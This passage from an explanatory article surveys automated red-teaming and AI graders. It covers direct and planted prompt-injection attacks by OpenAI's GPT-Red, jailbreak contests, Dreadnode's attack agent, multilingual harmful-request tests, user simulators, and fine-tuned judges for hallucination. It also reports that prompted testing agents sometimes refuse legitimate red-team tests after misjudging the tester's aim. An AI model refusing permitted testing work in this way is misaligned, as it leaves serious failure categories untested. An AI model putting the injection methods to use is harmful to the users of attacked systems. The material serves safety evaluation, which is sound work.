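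OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections (those in a user's own message). A tester that helped to train a model is no longer an independent check on it, so this figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists other attackers. Wallace and colleagues also held back from training the stronger half of one set of attacks and whole categories of task. In these harder tests, which used planted text, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks each time and 89% at best.

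### Comparing success rates of people and machines

A result of 84% against 13% does not mean that GPT-Red is six times as good as a human tester. Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red is not better at everything, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in the contest behind the comparison. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. These rates count each attempt separately. The rate for people could be very different if a scenario counted as broken once any of the 464 had broken it.

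The contestants also varied in skill and effort. They could switch freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had an outsized effect on the results. An attack generally had to cause the harmful action and leave no trace in the agent's final answer to the user. The contest results do not measure what a hired expert would achieve in a week of work on one product.

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site run by the security company Dreadnode where people practise attacking language models. Users who automated their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

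"Automated" here mostly means that a person wrote a script, so these results are not evidence about fine-tuned test writers. The people who wrote scripts may also have been better at the job. Mulla and colleagues counted a user's work on a challenge as automated if the user ran a script at any point, even after working by hand. These mixed cases had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. The researchers relied partly on AI graders to decide which sessions were automated, and the graders disagreed. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions, while GPT-4o identified 881.

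Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. Across Crucible, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, 8 of them at that rate would include at least one success about 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always include one. Real attempts are not independent, which is why the actual gap was much smaller, but two equally skilled testers can clearly succeed in very different shares of their sessions if one makes about sixty times as many attempts.

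Automation's persistence is still useful. One automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have carried on that long. People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. This comparison is also skewed, because people are unlikely to write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

A fairer comparison would give people and machines the same number of attempts, or the same budget, on the same model. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) matched the number of attempts and report that their automated search found 47 failures while experts found 12, though they tested only one model. Even with matched attempts, the count depends on what the researchers accept as a separate failure, and *Effective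 Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red-teaming has no standard definition of success.

### Failures that are not on the list

Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that all these comparisons share a more basic limit. Someone decides in advance which harms count, so the comparisons can show which testers are better at finding those harms, but not whether the list is missing any. According to Gaikwad, an automated tester won't notice an omission however hard it searches.

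Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, calls this the *threat-model coverage gap* and draws on older examples from other fields, in which tests were sound for what they covered but missed important failures. Cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics of bank security, until a 1993 survey found that almost all cash machine fraud came from faulty implementation and human procedures. Makers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

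Developers can learn about missing harms after release and add them to the list. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, but notes that the main databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news. A harm to Yoruba speakers in Nigeria is less likely to appear in those databases.

To see whether such a gap exists in a current model, Gaikwad machine-translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and used another small Meta model to grade the answers. None of the 75 English answers was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in the other five languages.

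The experiment ran on a laptop in about two hours, and no speaker of the languages checked the translations or the verdicts. Gaikwad treats the figures as a lower bound, because machine translation loses slang and local references that a real attacker would use. But a weak grader could also raise false alarms in Yoruba, which would make the figures too high. The significance test treats the 375 translated answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests. Most of the difference comes from the 25 requests that include extra context: 24 of their 125 translated answers were unsafe, compared with 11 of 250 for the plain requests. Zero failures in 75 English answers is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%.

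Even if the gap is real, the experiment shows only that testing in English can miss failures in other languages. A person chose the languages and machines did everything else, so it doesn't show that automation can't find those failures. Gaikwad says the thesis would be in doubt if an automated tester working from an English-language list found local harms as often as local people do. Nobody seems to have run that experiment.

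Models can also help write the list. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which developers name the dimensions that matter for a product, such as types of harm, regions and formats. A prompted model then fills in each dimension and combines the entries into tests. When the researchers tried this for an imaginary product, about 41% of the tests mentioned a region by name, compared with none from a version of Perez and colleagues' prompting method. Oddly, five entries accounted for more than half of the mentions, and one of them was Micronesia. The method also won't add regions if developers don't think to name them as a dimension.

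GPT-Red's discovery of new kinds of attack doesn't count against Gaikwad's argument either, since the researchers gave the model its goals. The auditor agents that OpenAI described in December 2026 are a better counterexample. They have more freedom to explore, and OpenAI's staff have used their findings to fill gaps in the company's fixed tests. A strong model could probably suggest some missing categories, but it is much less certain that it would suggest the ones that matter to a pharmacy's customers in Lagos, and asking some of those customers is inexpensive.

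### Simulating ordinary users

A pharmacy chain also needs to test how its assistant responds to customers who aren't trying to make it fail, which it can do with a user simulator. The usual way to make one is to instruct a chatbot to play a user, but developers train chatbots to be clear, thorough and agreeable, and many users are none of these.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM, a Microsoft model fine-tuned to play the user in a conversation. The researchers started with about 384,000 real English conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each one, leaving out the details. The researchers then trained the model to write the user's next message, given the summary and the conversation so far. They also trained it to recognise when the user would end the conversation, which real people usually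 do without saying goodbye.

Training started from the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which Meta had not yet trained to be an assistant. Starting from the assistant version gave worse results. More generally, better assistants were often worse at playing users. For example, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on four of six measures.

One measure was whether the simulator stayed in its role as the user. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, the assistant said it was unsure and asked for help, and the researchers checked whether the simulated user started answering the question itself. GPT-4o stayed in its role 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation at the right point.

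Naous and colleagues then tested an assistant based on GPT-4o on 65 maths and programming problems, with each simulator in turn playing the user. The assistant scored 74.6% with a prompted GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM. Tests with a prompted simulator may therefore make a product look better than it is.

But a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. UserLM passed on only about 76% of the information in each problem, compared with about 85% for the prompted GPT-4o, and it often added demands not in the original. Only some real users do both, and the researchers compared the simulators on these problems only with each other, not with people. Some of the 17-point drop could come from the simulator's mistakes, since UserLM is a small model and needed extra rules to keep it on track.

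UserLM also imitates a broad mix of ChatGPT users writing in English. Naous and colleagues suggest fine-tuning it further for particular groups, and say that work with real experts is still necessary in fields such as law and science. A pharmacy chain with a few thousand recorded chats could try fine-tuning UserLM on them, then check whether the chain's assistant fails as often with simulated customers as with real ones.

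### Prompted agents and refusals

Fine-tuning a tester requires data or a reliable reward, and a good deal of computing power, whereas a prompted agent needs only instructions and improves whenever a better general model comes out. Dreadnode has built such an agent, which chooses attack methods from a catalogue, runs them and grades the results. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a trial in which one person used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks had 68 goals, and 85% of the attacks succeeded.

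Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the rate is weak evidence about current frontier models. The agent used the same model, Kimi 2.5, to attack and to grade. Testing every harm with every method would take days instead of hours. Nobody has formally compared the agent with human experts. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of its developers, said that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, at manipulation that depends on context, and on new kinds of targets with little history of attacks. A person also has to decide which findings are real and matter for the product.

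Prompted agents also sometimes refuse to set up tests. Dheekonda has seen the model behind the agent decline legitimate tests because it misclassified the tester's aim as harmful. Strongly safety-trained models do this most for sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical weapons, which is why Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5. These refusals leave some of the categories where failures are most serious untested, and a reader may not realise this if the final report gives only an overall success rate.

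OpenAI's researchers start from models without safety training because a test writer with that training might refuse. Beutel and colleagues found this important, and Wallace and colleagues used an internal model of this kind in several experiments. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it, and outside evaluators usually can't get models without safety training either. They can instead fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, or prompt a model that refuses less often. Either way, they may be testing the strongest models with a weaker tester than the developer has.

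## Experiments with models trained to grade answers

In large tests, a grader usually decides which answers are failures, and most graders are prompted models. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 healthcare studies used graders without medical specialisation, and only 11 used supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have trained specialised graders since 2023, hoping for good verdicts from cheap models that a developer can run without sending private data to another company.

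### Inputs and verdicts

Besides the question and the answer, a grader usually receives some criteria, such as an instruction to put correctness first and ignore length. It often writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Some graders receive two answers and choose the better one, a task that Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write as

(*Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂) → (*C*, *V*),

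where *Q* is the question, *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the answers, *C* is the optional reasoning and *V* is the verdict.

Most of the research uses pairs of answers, because it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a mark. But a developer who wants a failure rate needs each answer judged on its own, since the better of two answers about a medicine may still be dangerous.

### Three ways to train a grader

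*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as an example: if 5 shirts take 4 hours to dry in the sun, how long do 20 shirts take? Suppose answer A sets out a neat proportion and gets 16 hours. The grader should choose answer B, which gives 4 hours because the shirts dry side by side.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a stronger model acts as a teacher. It reads the question and both answers, then writes its reasoning and a verdict several times. For example, five of eight attempts might choose answer B. The developer then discards the other three and trains the grader to reproduce those five word for word.

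*Preference training* also uses the discarded attempts. The developer pairs an attempt that ends in B, *y*⁺, with one that ends in A, *y*⁻. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]).

Here π is the probability that the grader gives to a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the text ending in B relative to the one ending in A. A larger β keeps the grader closer to its starting point.

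*Reinforcement learning* can train a grader without a teacher. In *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the grader writes its own reasoning and receives a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, whatever the reasoning. The training compares several attempts at the same item. If B is the right verdict and six of eight attempts choose it, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about 0.58, and each wrong one scores about −1.73. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight choose B, every score is zero and the item contributes nothing to training.

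All three methods require someone to know that B is right. That is easy for the shirts example, but 17,000 of the 22,000 training pairs for J1 start from real chatbot requests, which have no answer key. For these, a model distorted the user's request and answered the distorted version, which counts as the worse answer. This saves paying people for labels, but it mainly teaches the grader to spot answers that miss the request, and an answer can be bad in many other ways.

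Reinforcement learning produced better graders than preference training on the same 22,000 pairs. On PPE, a large collection of answer pairs, J1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 69.6% with a 70-billion-weight Llama model. EvalPlanner, an earlier grader trained with a preference method called DPO, scored 67.9%. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, J1 scored 59.8% and EvalPlanner scored 54.1%. The same small model scored 55.5% without either kind of training, so preference training made it slightly worse.

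Newer work combines these methods. Qian and colleagues had several models discuss each item and kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the right verdict. They trained a single 14-billion-weight model to write out such a discussion by itself, and used reinforcement learning to improve its verdicts. Finally, they adapted it to each new field with 200 to 500 labelled examples, a number that a pharmacy chain could probably afford. This last step raised its accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, from 74.5% to 77.9%.

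A grader that reasons at length can reach its output limit before giving a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a trained grader whose JudgeBench score fell from 88.3 to 83.7 under a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), because some outputs were cut off.

### Prometheus and what graders learn

Prometheus, released in 2023, is one of the best-known early graders. Its developers used GPT-4 to generate questions, answers and scores covering thousands of criteria, then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on this data to score one answer at a time.

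On its own test set, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found that a later version of GPT-4 had a correlation of only 0.74 on the same set. Prometheus predicted the earlier GPT-4's scores better than the later version did, which suggests that it had learned how one particular labeller scores answers.

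Huang and colleagues then tried Prometheus and three other fine-tuned graders on one another's tests. On one set of answer pairs, Prometheus matched the human labels for 29% of pairs when it chose between the answers directly, and 45% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-4 matched the labels for 76%.

The graders did worst on pairs in which the wrong answer was more fluent or longer than the right one. Across four sets of such pairs, they chose the right answer between 17% and 47% of the time, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 chose it 64% to 77% of the time. Graders like these might well prefer the neat proportion in the shirt example. New instructions didn't help much either. Prometheus and another grader, Auto-J, did about equally well at spotting hallucinations whether or not they were asked about them.

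To find out what the graders had learned, Huang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of the graders' size that outputs only a label, on the same data. It came close to the full-sized graders on three of the four test sets. The newly trained models also agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4. They concluded that a fine-tuned grader is in effect a classifier for its training task. They suggested using it for the half of the cases where it is most confident and sending the rest to GPT-4. This raised one grader's average score from 69.7 to 77.5, close to the 78.9 for GPT-4 alone.

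Those graders were small models from 2023, and some later ones have done better. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a 32-billion-weight grader that does about as well on general tests as the ordinary chat model of the same family, so training a model to grade need not ruin its other abilities. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) combines supervised training with a reward for the right verdict. In tests by Qian and colleagues, its 7-billion-weight version scored 63.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 57.7% for Qwen2.5, a general model of the same size. However, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), whose tests include the 2024 version of Prometheus, supports the view that most specialised graders are too limited for general use.

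The best recent evidence for Huang and colleagues' explanation is in Xu and Gao's *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026). Their graders read logs of an AI agent's work and had to find the step where the agent went wrong. The test's makers had inserted one error into each of 311 logs. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error in all but one log, so a grader could score 99.7% by picking the last step with any reasoning.

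Xu and Gao fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights on these logs. Both scored at least 99.7%, compared with 58.8% for a prompted GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. The smaller model lost 98 or 99 points, depending on the training run, and the larger one lost 31 or 36. GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.

The larger model still ended up ahead of GPT-4.1, but it may have used another cue. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time, without comparing steps, found the error in all 311 original logs.

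The same thing could happen to a pharmacy's grader. If most of the wrong replies in its training set came from an old version of the assistant, the grader might learn to recognise the old version's phrasing. The developer can check for this by having someone reword a sample of replies without changing the medical content and seeing whether the grader's verdicts change.

### The order of the answers

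A grader that compares two answers may also favour one because of its position. An 8-billion-weight Llama model that had not been trained to grade chose the better answer in 67% of JudgeBench pairs in one order and 42% in the other, according to Whitehouse and colleagues. Researchers therefore often report *consistent accuracy*, which counts a pair only if the grader is right in both orders. Guessing at random each time gives 25%, and always choosing the first answer gives 0%.

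Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on both orders of every pair of answers. In one version, they gave the reward only if both verdicts were right. On questions with checkable answers, the share of the 8-billion-weight model's verdicts that flipped when the order changed then fell from 37% to 29%. Scoring each answer separately worked better, with consistent accuracy (the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders) of 54%, compared with 44% for the version with the stricter reward. Order can't affect separate scores, though 9% of pairs ended in a tie.

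Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured consistency without labels in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had graders compare each question's 15 pairs of answers in both orders. A pair counts as inconsistent if swapping the answers doesn't reverse the verdict (a tie should stay a tie). The table gives the results for a hard set, in which all six answers come from the same model and are similar in quality.

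| Fine-tuned grader | Inconsistent pairs before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | 69% | 49% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 69% | 76% |
| M-Prometheus-7B | 82% | 53% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 82% | 64% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 77% | 59% |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 57% | 44% |

Fine-tuning made five of the six models more consistent. Feng and colleagues suspect that JudgeLRM-3B got worse because it picked up biases in its training data. But prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on only 25% of pairs, and even Qwen3-4B, a small general model from 2025, on 39%. A developer with an old fine-tuned grader might gain more by switching to a newer general model. Prompted models were also 16% less inconsistent when they first wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair.

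People were inconsistent on 33% of a sample of the hard pairs. Different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a grader that always picked the longer answer would be almost perfectly consistent. Among 13 prompted models, the less consistent ones made more mistakes on labelled tests, but that link may not hold for graders that have learned a cue from their training data.

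### Fine-tuned graders against strong general models

Fine-tuning usually makes a model a better grader. Training with J1 raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 48.6% to 60.0%. It is less clear whether fine-tuning beats prompting a stronger model. On the same test, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 64.2% and DeepSeek-R1, which is almost ten times the size of the Llama model, scored 68.9%. The J1-trained model beat o1-mini on the other five measures that Whitehouse and colleagues report, but beat DeepSeek-R1 on only one of the six.

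Qian and colleagues similarly found that a general reasoning model with 70 billion weights had a better average rank than all eight earlier specialised graders in their comparison, and only JudgePanel ranked above it. Neither team compared its grader with a 2026 frontier model, so it is unclear from these results whether fine-tuned graders are still more accurate.

The strongest general model isn't always the best grader. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 graders of multi-turn conversations, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and GPT-5.5 second. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than its strength at answering questions would suggest. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, ranked below the leaders but cost less than a tenth as much as Gemini. An ordinary small model can therefore provide some of the savings that once required a fine-tuned grader.

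A grader that is given the correct answer may not need training. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, using prompts alone. Each model received a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right in 89.55% of its 64,824 verdicts, and a version with 3.8 billion weights reached 88.22%.

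That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the solutions were correct. On one of the eight question sets, the two models that wrote the solutions averaged 89% correct, so a grader that passed every solution would have scored about 89% there. Overall accuracy doesn't measure how many incorrect solutions a grader misses.

Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable grading doesn't require large proprietary models, but they tested none for comparison. The small models' accuracy also varied with the subject. When limited to one-word answers, Qwen2.5-7B was right 95.9% of the time on mathematics and 58.7% on general reasoning. When the task changed to scoring whole conversations, Phi-4 fell from first place to ninth, and a version of it trained to reason came first. That test compared the small models' scores with those of two much larger models, so it measures agreement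 with those models, not with people.

Instructions could also make a weak grader much worse. When told to be lenient, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 86.8% to 76.6%, while Qwen3-14B hardly changed.

### The shelf life of a trained grader

Developers train a grader on answers from existing models, but it will have to grade answers from later ones. Singh and colleagues tested how much accuracy it loses when it does.

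Singh and colleagues used 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems and 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many fields. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On the mathematics problems, four older or smaller models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the other five were right 42% to 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues call these groups weak and strong. They paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so that a grader couldn't succeed by recognising which model had written which answer. The pairs from the weak and strong groups covered the same questions.

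They then trained three models as graders, using SFT, DPO or both, with GPT-4o as the teacher. The mathematics graders each learned from about 70,000 pairs. The main measure is

FutureProof = Acc_strong(*J*_weak) − Acc_weak(*J*_weak),

where *J*_weak is a grader trained on weak models' answers and the label on Acc indicates whose answers it is judging. A negative value means that the grader is less accurate on the stronger models' answers. The table gives consistent accuracy on mathematics questions that the graders had not seen in training. The last column is for graders trained on strong models' answers instead. Some differences don't match exactly because of rounding.

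| Grader and training | Weak answers | Strong answers | FutureProof | Strong answers, after training on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 30.8% | 27.8% | −3.0 | – |
| SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | −4.2 | 42.2% |
| DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | −5.5 | 40.9% |
| SFT and DPO | 58.5% | 55.3% | −3.2 | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B, untrained | 33.8% | 29.1% | −4.7 | – |
| SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | −4.0 | 43.9% |
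| DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | −1.6 | 59.2% |
| SFT and DPO | 56.7% | 53.3% | −3.5 | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B, untrained | 40.8% | 38.0% | −2.7 | – |
| SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | −0.9 | 47.7% |
| DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | −3.2 | 69.7% |
| SFT and DPO | 71.4% | 65.2% | −6.2 | 71.1% |

Every trained grader was less accurate on the strong models' answers. The average loss was 3.6 points for trained graders and 3.5 for untrained models, so most of the drop probably happens because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. Singh and colleagues instead interpret it as a failure to generalise from the training.

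Retraining still helped. Graders trained on strong answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on such answers than graders trained on weak ones, with the smallest gains from SFT. They also remained usable on older answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of graders trained on weak answers.

Singh and colleagues also tried giving existing DPO graders one more round of training on strong answers, which requires less work than training from scratch. This raised accuracy on strong answers by only 3.3 points for the Llama grader and by less than one point for the other two, though they describe the results as encouraging. Training from scratch on strong answers with DPO raised it by between 4.3 and 7.0 points.

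An outdated grader was still far better than an untrained one. Mistral 24B graded strong answers with 38.0% accuracy without training and 65.2% after both kinds of training on weak answers. The table of accuracies doesn't include a prompted frontier model, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to retrain an old grader or replace it with a general model.

On the multiple-choice questions, the trained graders' accuracy on strong answers fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Each test had 2,500 pairs, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 2 points, and losses this small could be due to chance. Retraining raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

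Singh and colleagues found that the graders were less accurate on questions they had never seen than on new answers to questions from the training set. On mathematics, Mistral 24B with both kinds of training on strong answers scored 81.3% on the training questions and 71.1% on the unseen ones. Untrained, it scored about 38% on both, so here the training does explain the gap. The grader had evidently learned something about the particular questions. A developer who checks a grader on its training questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy on customers' new questions.

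### Questions without a known right answer

Most of these experiments use questions with a known right answer, because that makes the grader's verdicts easy to check. Laddha and colleagues give the grader that answer, and say that grading without it is a different, harder task. They also warn that their results may not apply to medical or legal questions.

Training a grader only on pairs of one right and one wrong answer leaves out important cases. Singh and colleagues had to drop a question for any model that got it right or wrong all 20 times. If an assistant gives the same wrong advice about a medicine every time, the training data for such a grader would include no examples of that error, even though consistent errors are among the most important to catch in testing. The data also includes no pairs of two good answers or two bad ones.

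Errors that researchers create on purpose may not resemble natural ones either. In another of Xu and Gao's tests, a simple classifier trained on the words of single steps found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Prompted GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, since all the coding errors in that test were inserted. Still, a developer who trains a grader on artificial errors should check it on natural ones before relying on it.

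For the pharmacy, checking a dose against the official leaflet is similar to the task in SLMJury, where the graders also had a reference answer. The experiments give much less guidance on training a grader to decide whether a reply should have told the customer to see a doctor.

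## How well AI graders of hallucination and bias agree with people

Before a developer uses a grader's verdicts in place of human labels, it needs to know how well the two agree. The usual check is an agreement study, which works better for hallucination than for bias. Hallucinations are statements presented as fact that are false or that the given sources don't support. Bias is an unjustified difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people or viewpoints.

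### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of answers that get the same verdict from the grader and from people. Suppose pharmacists label 1,000 of the assistant's answers and find that 50 (5%) are wrong. The table shows how three imaginary graders might do on the same answers.

| Grader | Wrong replies caught | Good replies flagged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
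|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% | 0 | 50% |
| Catches half | 25 of 50 | 25 of 950 | 95% | 0.47 | 74% |
| Catches all | 50 of 50 | 50 of 950 | 95% | 0.64 | 97% |

All three have 95% agreement with the pharmacists, although one of them is useless and another never misses a wrong reply.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

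where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if the grader handed out the same number of passes and fails at random. The grader that catches half the wrong replies fails 5% of all replies, as the pharmacists do. Chance alone would give 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's guide, treats values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate.

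Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If half the replies were wrong, the grader that catches every failure would have a kappa of about 0.95 instead of 0.64, while wrongly flagging the same share of good replies. Kappas from tests with different failure rates are therefore hard to compare.

*Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem. It averages the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and the share of good answers that it passes. But a developer still needs to see the two shares separately, since misses matter more than false alarms. The same guide describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 checked summaries against their sources. The model passed more than 95% of the accurate summaries but caught only 30% to 60% of the inaccurate ones.

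### Checking one answer claim by claim

The standard way to check an answer for hallucination is to split it into claims and look for evidence for each. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, give an example in which a model summarises a discussion about airlines. One speaker mentions that some airlines blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labour problems. The other accepts the excuse for weather but not for labour. According to the model's summary, some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence contains four claims:

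| Claim | Evidence in the discussion | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control | The first speaker reports this | Supported |
| Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control | The first speaker reports this | Supported |
| Experts disagree about weather | The second speaker accepts this excuse | Not supported |
| Experts disagree about labour problems | The second speaker rejects this excuse | Supported |

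The score is the number of supported claims divided by total claims, here 3/4 or 75%. For a safety test, it is often better to fail any answer with an unsupported claim. Otherwise, a reply with nine harmless true statements and one that gives a dangerous dose would score 90%.

FActScore, introduced in 2023, scores model-written biographies this way. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims, and comparing each claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. SAFE, from 2024, lets the grader search Google for evidence.

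Small error rates add up over this many claims. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one claim in about 45% of accurate answers that contain 30 claims (1 − 0.98³⁰), and those answers would fail.

Splitting sentences into separate claims doesn't clearly make the verdicts more accurate either. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 check each claim separately, its balanced accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, and that of their own best checker fell by 1.4 points. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive. However, it does show which part of a sentence is wrong, which helps a person reviewing the verdict.

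### Supplied documents and the wider world

In the airline example, the checker only needs to compare the summary with the discussion. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls this *grounded* factuality and distinguishes it from checking what a model says from memory, which is what FActScore does.

A grounded checker can pass a false answer. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer as faithful if it matches the supplied document, even when the answer is incorrect. If the pharmacy's database lists an outdated dose and the assistant repeats it, the paper's checker should pass the reply. Tang and colleagues count a claim as supported if any one of several documents supports it, so a dose could pass because it appears in an old leaflet, even if the current leaflet contradicts it.

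Graders can also make the opposite mistake. In a grounded check, a true statement about a medicine counts as a hallucination if the supplied leaflet doesn't support it, but a grader that relies on its training instead of the leaflet may fail to flag it. In one early test described in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators*, more than half of the graders' failures involved statements that were true but conflicted with the supplied text.

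Checking against outside sources would catch the outdated dose if the search finds a current source. But when a search finds nothing, the claim may be false or just obscure. A pharmacy would probably do best with a grounded check against official leaflets, with someone responsible for keeping them up to date.

### How well the checkers do

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their best checker, a model with 770 million weights, mostly on existing data and partly on examples written by GPT-4. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. The checker reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for a prompted GPT-4. Running the whole test cost $0.24 with the checker and $107 with GPT-4.

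Progress since then has been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a score of 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general model. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model with a billion weights that scored 78.1%, slightly ahead of a later MiniCheck model seven times its size. The ThinknCheck model writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and a version without this step scored 57.5%. In November 2026, *GauntletScore* (2026) reported 79.5%, about level with the best published checkers. The collection has grown from ten datasets to eleven, so the 2024 scores are not exactly comparable with the later ones.

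A balanced accuracy of 80% is not good enough to replace people when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 80% of wrong replies and passes 80% of good ones. Among the pharmacy's 1,000 replies, it would catch 40 of the 50 wrong ones and also flag 190 of the 950 good ones. About five in six of the replies it flagged would be good.

The scores behind the average also vary widely between datasets. *GauntletScore* reached 90.6% on one dataset but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to expert-written questions. GPT-4 had scored 59.2% on ExpertQA in 2024.

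Lynx is a fine-tuned checker from Ravi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Patronus AI. It passes or fails each answer after comparing it with a document. On their own test, HaluBench, the 70-billion-parameter version was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o.

That small lead depends on how the researchers made the test. They created the errors in four of its six parts by having GPT-4o alter correct answers, and Lynx was trained on errors made the same way. Lynx beat GPT-4o on three of those four parts. On RAGTruth, where people marked the hallucinations in models' ordinary answers, Lynx scored 80.2% and GPT-4o 84.3%. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers contained hallucinations, so a grader that marked every answer as free of hallucinations would have scored 82.2%.

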